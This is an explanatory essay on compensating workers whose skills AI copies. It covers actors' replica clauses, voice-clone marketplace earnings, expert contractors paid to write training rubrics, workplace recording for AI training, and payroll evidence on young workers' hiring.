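Some actors get only a single payment. Performers hired under Schedule F receive a high flat fee for a whole film, which includes use of their replicas in that film. Background actors are paid for the day they are scanned, and that payment also covers use of their replicas in the same film. A studio must still hire a set number of background actors in person. If that number were 80 and a stadium scene needed 500 people, replicas could fill the other 420 places for no further fee.

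The union's members approved a four-year successor agreement in June 2026, with 91% of votes in favour, according to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026). The table shows some of the changes, as summarised for agents in the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026).

| Situation | 2023 agreement | 2026 agreement |
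|---|---|---|
| Studio builds a replica from a film's own footage, without a scan | Not explicitly covered | Same protection as a scanned replica |
| Studio uses a replica that it did not make itself, such as one the actor owns | Consent needed, no minimum fee | At least the daily minimum, plus residuals |
| Replica dubs the actor into another language | No consent needed | Consent needed for films that start shooting from July 2027 |
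| Actors go on strike | Studio may use a replica if the actor had already consented | No use where consent is required and the actor could refuse to work |

The strike rule closes the gap that hurt the musicians in 1943, when companies could go on selling what their bands had already recorded.

When a studio pays an actor's own rate for the use of a digital replica, it saves nothing on that actor's wages, though it may still save on travel, sets and crew. This protects other actors less. A popular actor who could make three films a year in person might appear in six by also using a replica. That actor would be paid for all six, while the actors who would otherwise have played the other three parts would earn nothing from them.

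Other clauses are meant to protect actors whom nobody has copied. A "synthetic" is an AI-generated character that looks human but resembles no recognisable performer. Under the 2026 agreement, studios say they don't intend to give a synthetic a human role unless the synthetic brings "significant additional value" to the film, even compared with a replica of a real actor. If a studio breaks these commitments, the union can seek damages above what a human would have earned. But the agreement doesn't define "significant additional value", as TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* reports, so arbitrators may have to decide what it means.

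Actors have much weaker rights when their work helps to train a general AI system. If a studio sells an outside company a licence to train a public AI model on its films, the studio must tell the union and, if asked, meet to discuss the licence, "including remuneration, if any", in the words of the Association of Talent Agents. Actors are therefore owed no set payment when their work is used with that of thousands of others to train a model, although a studio that reuses an actor's face owes them a day's pay.

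### A voice for three cents

The actors' agreement sets out what replicas should earn, but the best figures on what copied voices have actually earned come from ElevenLabs, which sells AI-generated speech. Anyone can upload recordings to its marketplace, make a clone of their voice and collect a fee whenever a customer uses it. By May 2026, ElevenLabs had paid voice owners over $22 million, twice the total six months earlier, and more than 10,400 people were earning money.

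That is an average of about $2,100 each since the marketplace opened. Over the last six months of the period, the average was about $175 a month. The company doesn't publish the spread of earnings, but its success stories suggest a wide one. The voice actor Jessica Anne Bogart earned more from the marketplace than from her previous five years of acting, and Simon Patrick, an audiobook producer, makes a full-time living from one popular British voice. If a few people earn that much, most must earn well below the average. In March 2024, the top voice made about $4,000 a month, according to ElevenLabs' *How much do voice actors make*.

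The fee for each use is tiny. An ElevenLabs guide, published when total payouts were just over $1 million, gives a base rate of three cents per 1,000 characters of text, and up to 20 cents for unusual or high-quality voices. At the base rate, a ten-minute script earns 27 cents, or $1.62 for an hour of speech.

A 70,000-word novel has roughly 400,000 characters, so a narrator whose clone reads it would earn $12 at the base rate and $80 at the highest. Patrick once faced a bill of at least $3,000 for an audiobook of his daughter's novel, which was that length. Authors can now produce one for under $100. At the base rate, a clone would have to read 250 such novels to earn its narrator $3,000. A person would need years to read that many aloud, but a clone can read them in parallel.

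Patrick could not afford the $3,000, so no narrator lost that job to a clone. Other uses look more like replacement. ElevenLabs advertises that game developers can cast characters "without booking a single studio session". It also describes a radio host in Idaho who makes commercials and station announcements with a rotating cast of cloned voices. Some of that work would once have gone to voice actors, and the marketplace pays only those whose voices customers choose. However, some customers who found Bogart's clone later booked her in person.

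The company's revenue gives some idea of how much the owner of the technology keeps. *ElevenLabs' CEO on $600m revenue and the AI labs* (Dina, 2026) reports annual sales of about $600 million. At the recent rate, marketplace payouts come to about $22 million a year, or less than 4% of sales. That percentage understates the voice owners' share of the sales they helped to make, because much of the company's income comes from other products. More than half comes from large organisations, many of which use its software to answer customers. The company also licenses its standard voices under separate deals.

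Investors valued ElevenLabs at $22 billion in September (ElevenLabs, 2026), about a thousand times the total its marketplace had paid out by May. Each clone is one voice among thousands, but they all depend on the company's speech model.

### A fee per use or a single payment

Before such marketplaces, voice actors who licensed a recording usually got a single payment. The difference between a single payment and a fee per use matters more as copies multiply, because in the formula for the average cost of an hour's work, a single payment is part of the training cost $T$, while a fee per use adds to the running cost $r$.

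In the trade where a copy costs $5 an hour to run and customers want 40 million hours of work, a single payment of $10,000 to the person whose skill was copied adds a fortieth of a cent to the cost of an hour. A fee of 50 cents an hour would earn that person $20 million. It would also keep the copy's price above $5.50, which helps anyone who still does the work in person.

The single payment is safer, because a fee of 50 cents per hour of use would yield only $5,000 if customers switched to another copy after 10,000 hours. A person can charge 50 cents only if customers can't get something just as good for less, which is why most people who license their voices on a marketplace with thousands of voices earn so little per hour of use.

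Famous voices are harder to replace with cheaper ones. A Netflix show about Willy Wonka in July 2026 used a clone of Gene Wilder's voice as its narrator. Wilder played Wonka in the 1971 film and died in 2016. His estate gave permission, according to the Chinese outlet 字母榜's *半年估值暴涨110亿美元，AI音频为什么比视频先赚到钱？* (2026), which also describes a licensed clone of Michael Caine's voice reading the *Odyssey*. Thousands of voices could have read either script more cheaply, but the producers of the Wonka show wanted the one that viewers associate with Wonka.

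### What an accountant has to license

Licensing has paid individuals well when anyone could tell whose work the copy came from, when the law or a contract let that person refuse permission, and when buyers wanted that person in particular. These conditions usually don't hold for an accountant's skill.

No part of a model trained on tax returns prepared by thousands of accountants is recognisably the work of one of them. Even if it were, that accountant would have few rights to enforce. Copyright protects the wording of a report but not the method behind it, the employer often owns the working papers, and since 2011 US law has effectively barred new patents on strategies for reducing tax. Clients mostly care that a return is correct and cheap, not whose skill went into it. AI developers do pay some professionals by the hour to help train models, but that pay does not grow with the number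 of copies of the model.

A strong enough legal right can be valuable even when the creator isn't famous. A drug patent can be worth billions, though people don't choose drugs based on who invented them. But such rights tend to belong to firms, and the Finnish inventors' 8% share shows how little of the money may reach the person who had the idea.

The musicians succeeded without fame or a legal right because their union included nearly all professional instrumentalists and a few companies made most of the records. Accountants would find this harder, because a developer can hire accountants in another country or learn from existing tax returns, much as Columbia could reissue Sinatra's recordings.

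Clients ask for a few professionals by name, such as a surgeon known for one difficult operation or a celebrated trial lawyer. These professionals could license replicas under their names. But if a rival sold an equally skilled replica without the name, they could charge only for what the name was worth to clients, not for the skill.

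## Contracts with experts who teach AI systems

An accountant without a famous name to license can still earn money by teaching AI systems. AI developers buy examples, grading criteria and corrections from professionals in many trades, mostly through companies that recruit the experts and deliver the finished data. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 among these companies.

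Models improved quickly at programming partly because a computer can check whether code works. Developers have no such check for retirement plans, so they pay people to write down what a good plan contains. Campbell's knowledge engineers similarly wrote down Aldo Cimino's rules for soup cookers.

### One task, from brief to training data

Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 of these workers for a 2026 feature in The Verge, excerpted by Longreads. Their accounts show how a project runs. A developer finds that its model is weak in some field and orders data from a company such as Mercor. An AI system interviews applicants on camera. Those hired sign a contract, undergo a background check and install software that monitors their computers. Managers refer to the developer only as "the client".

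Suppose a financial adviser joins a project on retirement planning. The adviser first writes a "stumper", a request that the model handles badly. For example, the adviser might ask whether a 62-year-old with $800,000 can afford to retire, and find that the answer leaves out the risk of a market crash in the first few years. The adviser then writes a rubric, a checklist for grading any answer to that request. It might give three points for considering an early crash and two for counting tax on withdrawals, and deduct four for recommending a product without mentioning its fees. Some projects also require a "golden output", an ideal answer, and a step-by-step account of how the expert reached it. Other workers review the result.

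The developer can now have the model answer the same request hundreds of times. A second model marks each answer against the rubric, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the expert spent five hours on the rubric at $120 an hour, the developer paid $600 for a rubric it can use to mark any number of answers. The developer then measures how much the model has improved and decides whether to order more data, change the brief or cancel the project.

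Some projects copy whole workplaces. Dzieza describes teams of consultants and bankers who invented a hundred or more documents for a fictional company, such as a mining firm considering a move into data centres. Other workers then tested models on tasks inside that company. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, wants to capture how particular firms work as well as how individuals work. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) says that Mercor bought the start-up Deeptune because its staff had recreated hundreds of business applications for AI agents to practise in.

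Other work needs no specialist training. In *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?*, the science writer John Horgan (2026) quotes a Mercor recruiting email that offers "generalists" work writing prompts and grading answers.

### What the listings offer

The rate for financial advisers in InvestmentNews' *Your colleagues may be teaching AI how to replace you* (2026) comes from a Mercor listing. Bloomberg reported the rates for lawyers, physicists and software engineers in October 2026. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) repeats Bloomberg's figures, so it is not independent confirmation. The table compares these rates with the median pay of US employees in 2024. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes that pay as annual figures, converted here to hourly amounts for full-time work.

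| Field | Advertised rate for teaching AI, per hour | Median employee's pay, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Financial advice | $90 to $150 | $49 |
| Civil rights law | Up to $400 | $73 (all lawyers) |
| Condensed matter physics | $170 | $80 (all physicists) |
| Software engineering | Up to $120 | $64 |

The difference is smaller than it looks because contractors pay for their own insurance and holidays. Benefits make up about 30% of what private US employers spend on staff, so a contractor would need to earn about $70 to match an adviser's $49 wage plus benefits.

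The best-known listings also pay far more than most. *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026), from AITraining.jobs, a job board that collects the platforms' listings, put the median of 3,262 advertised rates at $50 an hour in early December. Rates differ widely between platforms, even within a field. For law, medicine and finance, the same site's *The AI Training Rate Card* shows $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners, although such a broad category must include very different jobs.

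### What people earn

Contractors' income also depends on how many hours of work they get, which advertised rates leave out. The best public figure on actual payments comes from Lora Kelley's New York Times article, reprinted in The Star as *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Mercor pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day. That is an average of about $133 each per day, which a contractor would earn in less than three hours at the $50 median hourly rate. If Mercor pays that much seven days a week, the average is about $930 a week.

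If the same 30,000 people worked all year, they would average about $49,000 each. But contractors come and go, so more people share the year's payments and the average must be lower. Foody says Mercor's network has more than five million experts, so 30,000 is less than 0.6% of it.

Total payments are growing quickly. Bloomberg put them at over $1.5 million a day in late 2025, according to Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*. Handshake, a recruitment company that started selling AI training work in 2025, told the Times that its annual revenue rate had risen from $550 million at the start of 2026 to $1 billion by April.

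Earnings vary widely between individuals. One playwright told Dzieza of making $10,000 a month. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) cites a radiologist who earned about as much in an hour as another contractor did in a week. The screenwriter Ruth Fowler lost seven projects on four platforms between February and April 2026, according to an extract from her account on Longreads. Mercor told her it tries to give workers as much notice as possible.

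Rates can also fall while the work stays the same. In November 2025, Mercor ended its Musen project, in which about 5,000 people tagged Instagram videos for Meta at $21 an hour. Dzieza found that Mercor then invited them to do the same job, renamed Nova, for $16, a 24% cut. Forbes reported a similar $5 drop at the time, and Mercor's spokesperson called the claims "inaccurate", according to VnExpress' *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*.

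Nearly all the Mercor workers Dzieza spoke to said that pay fell or targets tightened as their projects went on. One retail expert had eight hours for each task at first, then five, then three and a half. At a hypothetical $60 an hour, pay per task would have dropped from $480 to $210 with no change in the hourly rate. These workers are not a random sample, and people with complaints may be more willing to talk to a reporter.

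According to Futurism, a survey led by the labour researcher Tim Newman found that about 86% of data workers had struggled to pay their bills in the previous year and nearly a quarter relied on public assistance. The survey covers data workers generally, so it is a poor guide to what doctors and lawyers earn.

### An hourly fee and no share

Most of these workers are independent contractors. They get no overtime, paid leave or unemployment benefit, and a project can stop without warning. Under US copyright law, contractors keep the rights to most kinds of work unless they sign them away, so buyers of data generally ask them to do so. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for small online tasks, gives the customer all rights as soon as the worker does the task.

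An assignment covers the rubrics and answers an adviser writes, but the adviser can go on using the skill behind them. Confidentiality clauses restrict what the adviser can do with the experience. One Mercor agreement let workers say only that they had provided expertise in a field to improve models for "a top AI lab". Matthew McMullen, an executive in the data industry, told Dzieza that this secrecy keeps pay down because workers can't prove to the next buyer what they have done.

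The adviser listing in InvestmentNews offers an hourly fee and a possible bonus for a strong résumé, but mentions no share of later revenue from the model. A voice actor on ElevenLabs' marketplace earns a fee each time a customer uses their cloned voice. Mercor also advertises "off-the-shelf data", which a seller can supply to several developers after paying the contributors once.

Investors valued Mercor at $20 billion in November 2026. Forbes estimates that each of its three founders owns 21%, worth $4.2 billion (EconoTimes, *Mercor’s $20 Billion Valuation Lifts Each Founder’s Estimated Wealth to $4.2 Billion*, 2026). Together, their stakes are worth more than eight years of payments to contractors at $4 million a day. But the valuation depends on expected profits, which can disappear. Dina (2026) reports in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that Mercor lost Meta as a client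 after a data breach. Mercor's employees could sell shares in the November funding round, but its contractors are not employees.

### A fair price or a sale below value

The fee may be a fair price for know-how that would lose its value anyway. Suppose an adviser's expertise adds $30,000 a year to their pay, and AI will match it in three years whether or not this adviser helps. Teaching for 100 hours at $120 an hour brings in $12,000, and refusing would not make the extra pay last any longer. The money can also matter a lot to someone without other work. Futurism reports that Mercor offered a recent PhD graduate on food stamps $55 an hour, far more than she earned as a cashier and substitute teacher.

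The fee may also be low only because developers can replace any one seller with another, as in the earlier example of 100 radiologists. A single seller would accept the fee in either case, so acceptance does not show which description is right.

How much a profession could charge for teaching AI depends on whether AI could learn the trade without any of its experts. Developers spend billions of dollars on data from experts, which suggests that experts as a group supply something hard to get elsewhere. A united profession might therefore charge much more. If developers could instead use public documents or models that train themselves, the fees are a windfall.

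The Nova pay cut looks like a case of replaceable sellers. The task had not changed, and the new rate was below California's minimum wage, yet people there kept working. But tagging videos takes little expertise, so it is weaker evidence about surgeons. By contrast, the work became harder for a linguist Dzieza interviewed, who had been writing three or four rubrics a week. By late 2025 the model could answer almost everything, and the linguist struggled to write even one. The project ended, and five months later the linguist still had no work.

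How much of the fee pays for know-how also depends on what else the expert could earn. A busy independent lawyer who could bill clients $400 an hour gains nothing extra by teaching AI at the same rate. An unemployed screenwriter might accept $45 an hour and be better off, even if the lessons are worth much more to the developer.

Experts may also sell knowledge that an employer paid for. Malone (2026), in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs*, asks what the trade will do to institutional knowledge. In Becker's account, a firm that pays for training can lose the worker to one rival. If an adviser at a bank teaches the bank's methods to an AI developer in the evenings, every rival that buys the model could benefit, and the bank has even less reason to train the next adviser. Trade secret law protects the bank's confidential methods, but not the general skill the adviser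 learned there.

### Employers who record their own staff

An employer can collect similar training data without hiring outside experts. Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) note in *Expertise capture in workplace AI* that Meta records employees' screens and keystrokes to train AI agents that carry out computer tasks. CNBC reported in April 2026 that the tracking covered employees' use of Google, LinkedIn and Wikipedia. The contractors who tagged videos for Meta charged for every hour of data they produced, whereas employees produce the recordings during work Meta already pays them to do.

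US law mostly favours the employer. The employer normally owns the copyright in what staff write at work. Employees who were not hired to invent usually own the patent rights to their inventions, but many employment contracts transfer these rights to the employer in advance. Federal law generally lets companies monitor their own devices, though a few states, including New York, require them to tell staff. None of these rules entitles employees to extra pay when an employer trains AI on their work.

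Courts let people who change jobs take their general skill and experience with them. For most of history, the former employer then lost the skill unless colleagues had learned it. With good enough recordings, the employer can keep a working copy after the employee leaves.

European law gives staff more say. German companies need the agreement of their works council, which employees elect, before they introduce technology that can monitor staff. Germany also requires employers to pay for inventions they claim from employees, and Britain does so when a patent brings the employer an outstanding benefit. The scientist Ian Shanks won £2 million from Unilever in 2019, after about 13 years of litigation, for a glucose-testing invention that had earned the company £24 million. An employee whose reply to an angry customer is used to train an AI system would have no such claim, because the reply is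 not a patentable invention.

### How a correction loses its author

Ekelhart and colleagues follow a correction through a customer-support system. An AI assistant drafts an unsuitable reply, and an agent replaces it with one offering an exception the company allows for customers in hardship. The system logs both replies and the agent's name. A quality team approves the exchange as an example, and software stores it in a form the assistant can search when a similar case comes up.

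The two versions also form a "preference pair", a training example that marks the second reply as better than the first. Engineers can use many such pairs to tune an adapter, a small set of extra numbers that changes how a model behaves while the rest of the model stays fixed. The company may later build the adapter into a new assistant, or use distillation, which trains the new assistant to imitate the old one.

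| Form of the correction | Tracing it to the agent | Withdrawing it |
|---|---|---|
| Log entry | Easy if the log keeps names | Possible if the company can find every copy |
| Stored example | Depends on good records, since one example may combine several sources | Possible for a separate item, but hard once software merges it into a summary |
| Tuned adapter | Rough estimates at best | Requires deleting the whole adapter or retraining it |
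| Successor system | Nearly impossible without records of every step | Deleting the original may change nothing |

The log and the stored example can be read and deleted separately, but an adapter mixes everyone's corrections into the same numbers. If 400 agents contributed and one wants to withdraw, the company can delete the adapter and lose all 400 contributions, or retrain it using the other 399. Researchers are developing "unlearning" methods that remove selected material from a trained model, but these can damage its other abilities, and their success is hard to verify. Deleting old logs doesn't solve the problem either, because a company that erases them after 90 days may have been using a model trained on them since the second week.

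Ekelhart and colleagues built this example from research on each technique, not by tracking a real correction through a company. The example shows how the link can disappear, but not how often employers do more than store examples. A company that only needs its assistant to look up past cases may never tune a model.

Once the link is lost, nobody can pay the agent a fee each time the correction improves an answer, but the company could still set up a fund and divide it in proportion to how much each person supplied. If an agent wrote 200 of the 10,000 pairs behind an adapter and the fund held $100,000, the agent would get $2,000. The musicians' fund of the 1940s also paid people without working out what each had contributed to a record. But paying by quantity would let agents earn more by making needless corrections.

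Being unable to withdraw contributions does more damage to workers' bargaining power, which in Cullen and colleagues' model comes from withholding recordings together. Once a successor system has been trained on those recordings, workers can strike to withhold new ones but can't take back what the system has already learned, so a union would need an agreement before training starts.

### Proposals for giving workers a claim

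Ekelhart and colleagues want companies to record who supplied each item and what the company later made from it, as each step happens. When someone left, the company could list their contributions and let them take general lessons, without client names or internal procedures. For example, a support agent might keep a rule of thumb about when to offer more time to pay, but not the case they learned it from. The authors say it is still unclear whether software can reliably separate the two. Their system would let contracts or the law decide who gets what.

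Existing European rules cover only part of this. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, lets people take a copy of personal data they have provided, but not what a company has inferred or made from it. People can also ask a company to erase their personal data, though the law requires employers to keep some records. The EU's AI Act requires record-keeping for high-risk systems, but not for most workplace assistants, and the records need not show which worker contributed what.

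In 2021, Britain's Trades Union Congress proposed "data reciprocity", a right for workers to collect and use data about their own work. In the United States, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in July 2025 that would let people sue companies for training AI on their personal data or copyrighted works without consent. The bill would help employees mainly where recordings contain personal data, since employers usually own the copyright in their employees' work. The economist Daron Acemoglu told Dzieza that people who sell data may need organisations like unions that own it collectively, so that buyers can't play one seller off against another.

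Some data workers have gone to court instead. In three class actions filed within six months, workers argue that Mercor controls its contractors so closely that they are really employees. Workers brought similar cases against Surge AI and Scale AI. Winning could get them overtime pay and a minimum wage, but not a share of the revenue from the models. It would also make their rubrics the employer's property by default, without an assignment.

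## Payroll, hiring and enrolment data

Few people will be paid to teach an AI developer, but cheap copies of a skill could affect anyone who enters the trade. The models of wages and training predict that employers will pay less for work AI can do, that they will hire fewer beginners if beginners produce less than the AI, and that fewer people will then choose to train. Economists have tested the hiring prediction far more than the others because payroll records list new staff but not what they are taught.

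### Young workers on American payrolls

The most detailed figures come from ADP, which runs payrolls for employers of more than 26 million Americans. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed firms with ADP records for every month from January 2021 to June 2026. Their sample included between 3.5 million and 5 million full-time workers each month. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could help with or take over, and divided them into fifths.

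Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of jobs and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young people in exposed jobs at the start, there were 89 at the end, but there would have been 110 if employment in those jobs had grown as fast as in the rest. The shortfall of 21 is 19% of 110. The authors emphasise this percentage, which was 15% in July 2025.

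Employment of older workers (aged 35 to 49) in the two most exposed fifths of occupations grew by about 10%. Across all ages, employment grew by about 6% in the whole sample and by 4% in the most exposed fifth.

Employers hired fewer young people into exposed jobs. Those already in such jobs did not leave or lose them more often than before. They could therefore keep learning, but some people who would have followed them never started.

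The kind of AI use also mattered. Anthropic publishes data on whether people hand a task over to its Claude models or work on it with them. In occupations where handing tasks over was one standard deviation more common, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew by about 10 percentage points less. Working with the model had no clear link to young people's employment, but was associated with slightly faster employment growth among workers over 40. This fits Ide and Talamàs's result that the least knowledgeable people do better when AI can only advise, although their model concerns pay, not the number of jobs.

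### Salaries that hardly moved

In the fourteen-worker example from Imas and colleagues, an average AI cut everyone's pay, but everyone kept their job. American payroll data so far show nearly the reverse. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base salary trends between jobs more and less exposed to AI, at any age. For people who stayed with one employer, pay after inflation grew a little more slowly in exposed jobs, but this was true of older workers too. Young recruits' starting pay was not clearly linked to exposure.

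Base salary leaves out bonuses, commission, overtime and shares, which make up a large part of pay in many exposed jobs. Employers are also usually reluctant to cut salaries. Suppose a firm pays new analysts $70,000, and AI reduces the value of a beginner's first-year work from $75,000 to $60,000. The firm could offer $55,000, but it may not want new analysts earning $15,000 less than colleagues who joined a year earlier. If it hires fewer analysts instead, the payroll data still show a salary of $70,000. The apprenticeship bargain depends on beginners being able to accept lower pay, so a starting salary that can't fall may keep out people who would have taken $55,000.

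Falling prices caused most of the pay cut in the fourteen-worker example, but actual prices may not have fallen much yet. In early 2026, Genre and Parpais surveyed some 7,000 French firms. The firms expected AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years, but they did not expect their own selling prices to fall significantly.

### Other explanations for the American gap

Critics of the first version of the ADP study argued that rising interest rates and the heavy hiring of office workers during the pandemic, not AI, had hurt young workers. US interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared.

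The authors tested several such explanations. The table compares employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, using data from firms with records back to 2018.

| Difference between occupations allowed for | Growth gap, percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 |
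| All three | 8.0 |

Interest rates make almost no difference here, but the test may miss the effect of higher rates on office work, because its measure of sensitivity comes from rate changes before 2020 and mainly reflects manufacturing and construction.

Adjusting for education halves the gap, and the 8 points that remain after all three adjustments could be due to chance. The education adjustment is right if the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared, or if demand for graduates fell for a reason other than AI. But if AI is best at what universities teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect. These explanations are hard to separate because no more than 35% of workers have a degree in any of the least exposed occupations.

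Over-hiring explains only part of the fall. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, rose by about 13 points between 2018–2019 and the middle of 2020, and has since fallen by about 30. The fall had reversed the boom by November 2022, and the other 17 points came afterwards. Leaving out technology firms and computer occupations barely changes the result.

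A national survey casts more doubt on the 19% figure because it shows a much smaller gap. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations lagged the least exposed by 13.2 points in the ADP sample but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, and the survey's margin of error includes zero. ADP's clients are larger than the average employer, and the main sample excludes firms founded after January 2021. If some young people who would once have joined a bank now join small new companies, the ADP figures show fewer young people at the bank but miss their new jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused.

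### Firms that advertise for AI staff

Comparing firms instead of occupations avoids having to guess which jobs AI can do. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025, updated May 2026), Hosseini and Lichtinger used résumés of 65 million US workers at more than 280,000 firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for a "GenAI integrator", someone to build generative AI into its work.

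Junior employment fell sharply at these firms after adoption. According to AI World's summary of the 2025 version, adopters' junior hiring slowed from the first quarter of 2023 while their senior employment kept growing. People with mid-level educational backgrounds lost the most.

That date is surprisingly early, because ChatGPT was only a few months old and few firms could have rebuilt junior jobs around it so fast. The adopters might have stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work, or because higher interest rates hit the kind of firm that later advertised for AI staff. Firms choose whether to adopt AI, so those that did might have ended up with fewer juniors even without it.

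### Canada, France and Denmark

In Canada, youth hiring fell more in jobs with low exposure to AI than in jobs where AI is more likely to replace people. According to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026), Statistics Canada compared the six months before November 2022 with the six months before August 2026. The hiring rate for employees aged 15 to 29 fell from 4% to 3.3% in the low-exposure jobs and from 3.2% to 3% in the others. The agency found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased departures.

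The Canadian hiring rate for coding jobs fell from above 5% around 2020 and 2021 to 2.5% just before ChatGPT's release, and then to 1.9%. About four-fifths of the fall came before the release. Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the study behind these figures, thinks firms may have hired too many people during the pandemic.

The Canadian and American results may both be right. Canada's figures include teenagers, many of whom work in shops and restaurants, while the main American ones cover full-time workers aged 22 to 25. The Canadian figures also come from a household survey, which is too small to follow narrow groups closely. The Bank of Canada reports that unemployed people from highly exposed occupations are finding it increasingly hard to get work, a trend that average hiring rates could hide.

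France looks more like the United States. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since the end of 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the drop at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. That doesn't mean 75,000 jobs disappeared each year, because fewer people left their posts, leaving fewer vacancies to fill, and some young people may have got temporary contracts instead. Firms that use AI intensively had about as many staff as other firms.

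Swedish employers also adjusted by hiring less. ProMarket reports a large fall in hires of 22- to 25-year-olds at highly exposed employers, while departures changed only about a quarter as much. Swedish rules generally protect the longest-serving staff, which makes it easier to leave a junior post empty than to dismiss a senior employee. But American firms similarly cut back on hiring, even though they face no such rules.

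The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in Denmark in 11 exposed occupations in late 2023 and 2024, asked about their use of AI chatbots, and linked the answers to official records. Chatbots had no detectable effect on earnings or hours, and the researchers could rule out an average change of more than 1%. Users said they saved about 3% of their working time. Danish records also show no effect on people early in their careers.

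These studies measure exposure in different ways. The ADP ratings describe what a model could do, whether or not anyone uses it. Hosseini and Lichtinger rely on job adverts, which can miss a firm that buys an AI tool from a supplier. The Danish surveys asked people with jobs, so they left out anyone who was never hired. They also ended in 2024, when most chatbots only assisted people, while the American gap kept widening until mid-2026. The Danish results are therefore good evidence that early chatbots did not change existing workers' pay, but weaker evidence about who will get a first job now that AI agents can finish whole tasks.

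### When software removed the simple tasks, or the expert ones

In *Expertise* (2025), the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson studied four decades of earlier automation, up to 2018. They compared official descriptions of what each occupation involved in the late 1970s and in 2018. They judged how expert a task was by how specialised the words describing it were.

Pay rose and employment fell in occupations where automation removed the simpler tasks, and the reverse happened where it removed the expert tasks. For example, accounting clerks and inventory clerks both did routine office work that computers could take over. Accounting clerks lost mostly simple tasks, and the smaller number who remained did harder work for better pay. Inventory clerks lost tasks that had needed some expertise, so more people could do the job and it paid less.

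Both changes follow from who qualifies for the remaining work. Suppose a clerk spends half the day adding up columns, which anyone can do, and half tracing errors, which takes two years to learn. If software takes over the adding, only people with the two years' training can do the remaining job. If it takes over the error tracing instead, anyone can do the job, and nobody has a reason to spend two years learning to trace errors.

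Average pay in an occupation is therefore a poor guide to whether training is worth paying for. Pay may rise while jobs for beginners become scarcer, as happened with accounting clerks, and employment may grow even where training no longer raises pay.

The recent American figures match neither pattern well. Fewer beginners are getting jobs exposed to AI, as we would expect if AI had removed the simple tasks, but base pay has not risen. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may be removing both simple and expert tasks, so that the effects on pay cancel out, or that salaries are slow to adjust. The figures also cover only three and a half years, compared with four decades in Autor and Thompson's data.

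### What students chose

Students in the United States have begun to avoid computer science. At the University of California, enrolment in the subject fell 3% in 2024 and 6% in 2025. In a Computing Research Association survey in autumn 2025, 62% of responding departments reported fewer computing undergraduates than a year earlier.

Demand also grew over the same period for other subjects that lead to junior work AI can do. Undergraduate enrolment in accounting rose by 12% in the year to spring 2025, according to the National Student Clearinghouse, which collects data from colleges. About 18% more people applied to American law schools for autumn 2025 than for autumn 2024.

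If students were responding to how easily AI can copy a skill, enrolment should have fallen in all three subjects. One difference is that only a licensed person can sign an audit or argue most cases in court, so accountants and lawyers keep some work even if AI does the drafting, while writing software requires no licence. Other factors may also explain the difference. Accounting firms had been complaining loudly of a shortage of accountants, several states were making it quicker to qualify, and graduates who can't find a job often go to law school.

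Students also turn away from computer science for reasons unrelated to AI. After the dot-com crash, the number of new computer science majors at American research universities roughly halved between 2000 and 2007. Bad news about jobs is enough to deter students, whatever the cause, and there was plenty of it in 2024 and 2025.

Enrolment by subject doesn't show how much skill people are acquiring in total. Someone who gives up computer science for nursing still trains for years. A shift to shorter courses or none would be more worrying, but the effect of AI would still be hard to separate from the effects of tuition fees and the job market.

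### Trainee places and training budgets

Evidence on trainee places is patchy. Britain's four largest accounting firms all took on fewer graduates in 2024 than in 2023, with cuts ranging from about 6% at PwC to about 30% at KPMG. Gizmodo reports that PwC's global chairman later said the firm had dropped a plan to hire 100,000 people by 2026 because "now we have artificial intelligence". That is an unusually direct attribution to AI, but the plan covered all kinds of staff, not just trainees, and demand for consulting had slowed since the firm announced the plan in 2021.

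A funding change will also make it hard to identify AI's effect in British apprenticeship figures. In January 2026, the government stopped paying for new master's-level apprenticeships in England for most people aged 22 or over. Accounting firms had relied on this money to train graduates, so they might now offer fewer of these apprenticeships regardless of AI.

The National Association for Law Placement found that a record 93.4% of American law graduates from the class of 2024 had jobs within about ten months. This is the latest figure from before AI agents became common. But in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, large law firms had already chosen many of these graduates for summer positions, so the figure mostly reflects older hiring decisions.

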